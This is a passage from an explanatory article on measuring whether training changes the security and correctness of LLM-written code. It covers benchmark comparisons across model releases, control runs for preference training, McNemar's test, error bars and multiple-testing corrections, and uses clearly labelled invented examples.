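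A model therefore has no single rate of writing secure code. A change on one test over time is more informative than a comparison between tests, as long as the tasks haven't leaked into the training data. CWEval is older than most of the models in the 32-model study, so leaked tasks could account for part of their improvement.

### What releases can't reveal about training

Even a real improvement between two releases doesn't identify the alignment method responsible, because developers rarely change only one thing at a time.

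In the 32-model study, the gap between working and secure code was 11 points narrower for DeepSeek V3.2 than for V3 with fifty attempts per task. The models are the same size, and neither reasoned before answering. Size can't explain the difference, but new data, different fine-tuning or a different reward could.

Qwen 3 Coder, a model specialised for programming, was clearly the least secure of three successive Qwen flagships on six of the 16 weaknesses with the most failures. Training for correctness may have damaged its security, but the three models also differ in size, and it was the only one that didn't reason before answering.

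Zhao and colleagues go further, concluding from Google's models that current training for reasoning improves correctness but isn't sufficient for security. Gemini 3 Pro solved many more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on tasks that all four models in the study had solved, only 21.4% of its solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% for the older model. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 24 to 37 of the 186 tasks, depending on the agent software. The shared set can't be larger than that, so a difference of nine points is two or three tasks at most. Google also probably changed much more than the training for reasoning between the two models.

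GPT-5's results seem to support the opposite conclusion. In October 2025, Veracode gave GPT-5 70% and GPT-5 mini 72%, while earlier models had mostly scored between 50% and 60%. Both are reasoning models, so reasoning may explain the improvement. Comparing GPT-5 with its chat variant, which answers without a reasoning stage, would avoid differences between model generations, but OpenAI could have fine-tuned the two on different examples and with different rewards. A difference in security could therefore come from that training or from the extra reasoning before each answer.

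Other results also make it unlikely that reasoning alone is the explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons, but it scored only 59% in the same round. GPT-5.2 had the smallest gap of the 12 models Cannavale and colleagues tested, even though they switched off its reasoning. It may still have benefited from training meant to improve reasoning. To separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of that training, a researcher would have to run one model with reasoning on and off, and also compare two models that differ only in that stage of training.

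Developers could settle some of these questions by publishing what they trained for. Cannavale and colleagues looked at two release documents. OpenAI's introduction of GPT-5.2 presents its coding ability mainly through tests of whether code works. Meta's model card for Llama 4, which describes the model and its evaluation, reports extensive attempts to get the model to help with catastrophic cyberattacks. But a model that is good at refusing to help attackers could still be bad at writing code that resists attacks.

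Controlled experiments are better evidence that training can narrow the gap. *SecureVibe* (2026) describes models that were trained for security, partly on material from GPT-5.6 Sol, and ended up with a smaller gap than GPT-5.6 Sol on SusVibes. A weaker model can have a smaller gap just because it solves fewer tasks, but the training also improved security results on SusVibes and BaxBench.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* suggests adding SafeCoder-style examples to training to address log injection and other weaknesses that persist across releases, an approach it describes as preserving functionality. Peng and colleagues had already tested SafeCoder on CWEval. On separate benchmarks for security and correctness, the CodeLlama model trained with SafeCoder wrote much more secure code than the base model and was no worse at programming. On CWEval, it wrote far fewer programs that were both working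 and secure than the base model did.

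## How can a developer tell whether a training run traded one for the other?

A developer who controls the training can change one thing at a time to separate the effects of different training stages, which comparisons between released models can't do. This requires extra training runs for comparison, a measure of quality not used in training, and enough tasks and repetitions to tell a real change from chance.

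### Which runs to compare

Suppose a developer runs DPO on pairs of working programs, one secure and one insecure, and the model then writes secure, working code for more tasks. The rejected programs may have taught it what to avoid. But the preferred programs may simply be better than what the model used to write, in which case SFT on those alone might have done as well. A control run can distinguish these explanations:

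| Run | Training data | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | The starting point |
| SFT control | The preferred programs only | Effect of better examples, compared with the original |
| Preference run | The same preferred programs, paired with rejected ones | Effect of the preferences, compared with the SFT control |

The preference run and its control should start from the same model and make the same number of updates. If the preference run consists of SFT and then DPO, the control should replace the DPO with more SFT.

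In theory, DPO can amount to SFT on the preferred answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if a model could set every probability freely, it would minimise the DPO loss at

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected answers come from the reference model, then $\pi_l = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and with $\beta=1$ the two cancel. That leaves $\pi_w$, which is also the optimum for SFT on the preferred answers. In their experiments, better preferred answers consistently improved the results, while changes to the rejected answers made little difference.

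Real training doesn't always work this way. In the LPO experiments, adding training on preferences made the code much more secure than SFT alone had. *Safer-Instruct* (2023), a study of harmlessness in chatbots, found that DPO improved on SFT with one dataset but not with another, so a developer has to run the control.

For reinforcement learning, the matching control uses the same tasks and tests but leaves quality out of the reward. Because Yao and colleagues included this control, they could show that rewarding code only for passing tests nearly eliminated secure database queries.

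### What to measure

The developer should evaluate the code with at least one measure of quality that wasn't used to build the training data or the reward. For example, if an analyser chose the preference pairs, the developer could score the trained model's programs by attacking them as they run. The developer should pick this measure before training, because afterwards it's tempting to favour whichever measure improved.

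Kadam's comparison of 66 techniques shows how much the choice of measure matters. Of the 29 aimed at security, 23 produced code that drew fewer warnings from CyberSecEval's analyser than best-of-$n$ sampling did, but only six produced more programs that both worked and resisted attack on CWEval. All 22 aimed at efficiency reduced measured running time compared with a single attempt, but only nine improved a score based on CPU instructions. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, so these counts are only a rough guide.

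Even an independent measure can give bad output a high score, so the developer should also record each program's length and whether the model refused, returned any code or hit the token limit. Refusals and empty answers should count as failures, because dropping them can make a model look better when it refuses hard tasks. A program can also score as secure because the model deleted code, so it helps to run an empty file through the scoring software before training. If the empty file scores well, the developer should change the measure to require working code.

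Length can distort a score in either direction. A program with four issues in 200 lines has 20 issues per 1,000 lines. Adding 50 lines of padding lowers that to 16 without fixing anything, so Kadam also reports the number of issues per program. Kadam cites research on chat models in which training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from human feedback, and found no study of code that controls for this effect.

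### A worked comparison

In this invented example, a model writes one program for each of 500 tasks before training and again afterwards:

| | After: works, secure | After: works, insecure | After: doesn't work | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: works, secure | 182 | 4 | 14 | 200 |
| Before: works, insecure | 24 | 108 | 18 | 150 |
| Before: doesn't work | 6 | 9 | 135 | 150 |
| Total after | 212 | 121 | 167 | 500 |

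The joint rate rises from 40% to 42.4% because 30 tasks go from a broken or insecure program to a working and secure one, while 18 go the other way.

McNemar's test uses only these 48 tasks, because the other 452 contain no information about which model is better. If training had made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The gap between gains and losses would then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{48}$, so

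$$z = \frac{30-18}{\sqrt{30+18}} = \frac{12}{\sqrt{48}} \approx 1.73$$

A gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time by chance ($p \approx 0.08$), so the improvement isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Some studies, such as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), apply a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the gap before computing $z$. Here that gives $z = 1.59$ and $p \approx 0.11$.

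An interval is more informative than a verdict. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which compares models before and after fine-tuning, uses the standard error

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, $c$ the number of gains and $b$ the number of losses. For the example, this is 1.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to +5.1 points. If the developer ignored the pairing and compared 40% with 42.4% as if they came from different tasks, the standard error would be 3.1 points, more than twice as large.

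The joint rate doesn't show whether the model gave up correctness for security, but the same test can if it is applied to each separately. After training, the model failed 32 tasks it had solved before and solved 15 it had failed, so the pass rate fell from 70% to 66.6% ($z = -2.48$, $p \approx 0.01$). On the 318 tasks it solved both times, 24 programs became secure and four became insecure ($z = 3.78$, $p < 0.001$). This run traded some correctness for security, although the joint rate barely moved.

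A small study can easily miss a loss in correctness, so finding no significant fall doesn't show that training did no harm. To claim that, the developer should decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, say two points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the change in correctness lies above −2 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such limits beforehand. It also compares two sets of answers from the same model, which should show no difference unless something is wrong with the measurement.

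The developer should also compare the preference-trained model directly with the SFT control. Suppose the preference run gains 3 points over the original model, which is just significant, and the SFT control gains 2.4, which isn't. That doesn't show that the preferences helped, because the two runs differ by only 0.6 points. The developer should test that difference with McNemar's test, as *TALAN* (2026) does for two fine-tuning methods. On one set of science questions, its own method correctly answered 28 that the standard method got wrong, while the standard method correctly answered 11 that its own method got wrong. With a different model, the counts were 17 and 15, which is no evidence of a difference.

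### How many tasks and samples?

A result from 500 tasks is uncertain partly because other tasks might have given a different answer, and partly because the same model might write a different program next time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. With $K$ programs per task from each model, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/K}{n}}$$

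Here $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the models varies from task to task, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's results vary between attempts at the same task. Sampling more programs per task reduces only the contribution from variation between attempts. If that contribution made up three quarters of the variance in the example, five programs per task would reduce the standard error from 1.4 to about 0.9 points. A gain of 2.4 points would then be significant, though the new samples might also show a smaller gain.

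*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares two training runs from the same checkpoint on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The difference between their scores had a $z$ of 1.7, which rose to 3.5 after Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints.

Five programs for each of 500 tasks don't count as 2,500 independent results, so the developer should average the results for each task and then compare the averages. Related tasks cause a similar problem. BaxBench repeats each scenario in many frameworks, so a model that learns to secure one scenario probably improves on several tasks at once. Miller found that allowing for this kind of overlap made the standard error 1.9 times as large on a benchmark that repeats the same maths problems in different languages.

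Lowering the temperature to make the results less random isn't a good alternative. Miller points out that this changes the behaviour being measured and can even increase the variation between tasks.

It helps to calculate before training whether the benchmark is large enough. The developer in the example would need about 1,300 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.4 points with one program per task. Many security benchmarks are much smaller. In Kadam's experiments, the margin of error was 5 to 9 points on CWEval's 119 tasks and 4 to 5 points on BaxBench's 392.

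### Repeating the training

More samples give a more precise estimate of one trained model's performance, but not of the training method's. Training depends on a random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples, and another seed might produce a better or worse model. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one benchmark, statistically significant differences appeared more often than the usual test predicts, and on another less often. A significant difference between two models therefore doesn't prove that one training method is better than the other.

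The remedy is to repeat both the preference run and its control with several seeds. Suppose three repetitions change the joint rate by +2.4, +4.0 and −0.6 points relative to the control. The average is +1.9, but with three repetitions the 95% interval goes from −3.9 to +7.7. Five repetitions with the same spread would narrow the margin of error from 5.8 to 2.9 points.

### Testing many attributes

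If a developer tests ten attributes at the 5% level and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%, assuming the tests are independent. Holm's procedure keeps this risk at or below 5%. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next smallest with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

In the worked comparison, the gain in security on the tasks solved both times and the loss of correctness both remain significant after correction for the three tests. The p-value for security is well below 0.05/3, and the one for correctness (0.013) is below 0.05/2. The p-value for the joint rate (0.08) is above 0.05, so it is unclear whether that rate changed.

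The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant, rather than the chance of any false alarm. With either procedure, the developer has to include every test, not just the interesting ones. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies the correction to all pairs of models for this reason.

### Tracing the trade-off

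One training run shows what happens with one balance between correctness and quality. Repeating it with different weights on quality shows what the method can achieve. In this invented example, the weight is on the security part of a reward:

| Weight on security | Pass rate | Joint rate | Share of working programs that are secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 38% | 51% |
| 0.25 | 73% | 44% | 60% |
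| 0.5 | 70% | 47% | 67% |
| 1 | 61% | 45% | 74% |
| 2 | 40% | 34% | 85% |

As the weight rises to 0.5, the model solves slightly fewer tasks but writes more programs that both work and are secure. Above 0.5, both rates fall, and only the share of working programs that are secure keeps rising.

The curve also makes comparisons with other methods fairer. Suppose a new method has a pass rate of 66% and a joint rate of 46%. Its joint rate is eight points higher than that of training on tests alone, but the old method with a weight of 0.5 does better on both measures. For preference training, a developer can vary the mix of pairs instead of the weight, as Xu and colleagues did by changing the number of ordinary pairs in ProSec.

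Choosing the best weight and reporting its score on the same tasks exaggerates the result, because the highest score is partly due to luck. The developer should choose the weight using one set of tasks and report results on another.

### Choosing between two models

Relative gains can make a weak model look like the better choice. A model whose joint rate rises from 4% to 7% has improved by 75%, while one that goes from 60% to 66% has improved by only 10%, even though it gained twice as many tasks and is far more useful. CodeLlama's 75% gain on CODAL also started from a low rate.

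Which model benefits more can also depend on whether the change is measured in relative or absolute terms. In Kadam's experiments, feeding analyser warnings back to the model removed 61% to 64% of maintainability issues for all four models. In absolute terms, it removed 13.6 issues per 1,000 lines for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17.9 for the weaker gpt-oss-120b, which had more to begin with. A developer can avoid this confusion by reporting the scores before and after, along with the difference in points.

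If one model is better on both correctness and quality, it is the better choice. Otherwise, the choice depends on how much a working but insecure program is worth. If a secure, working program is worth 1, a broken one 0 and an insecure, working one $w$, then in the worked comparison the original model's programs are worth a total of $200 + 150w$ and the trained model's $212 + 121w$. The trained model is better if $w$ is below 12/29, or about 0.41.

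For a script that only its author will run, $w$ may be close to 1, which would favour the original model. For a server that stores passwords, an insecure program could be worse than none, which would make $w$ negative and the trained model the better choice. For values of $w$ between these, the better choice is less certain because the gain of 12 secure programs could be due to chance. If the true gain were zero and nothing else changed, the trained model would be better only when $w$ is negative.
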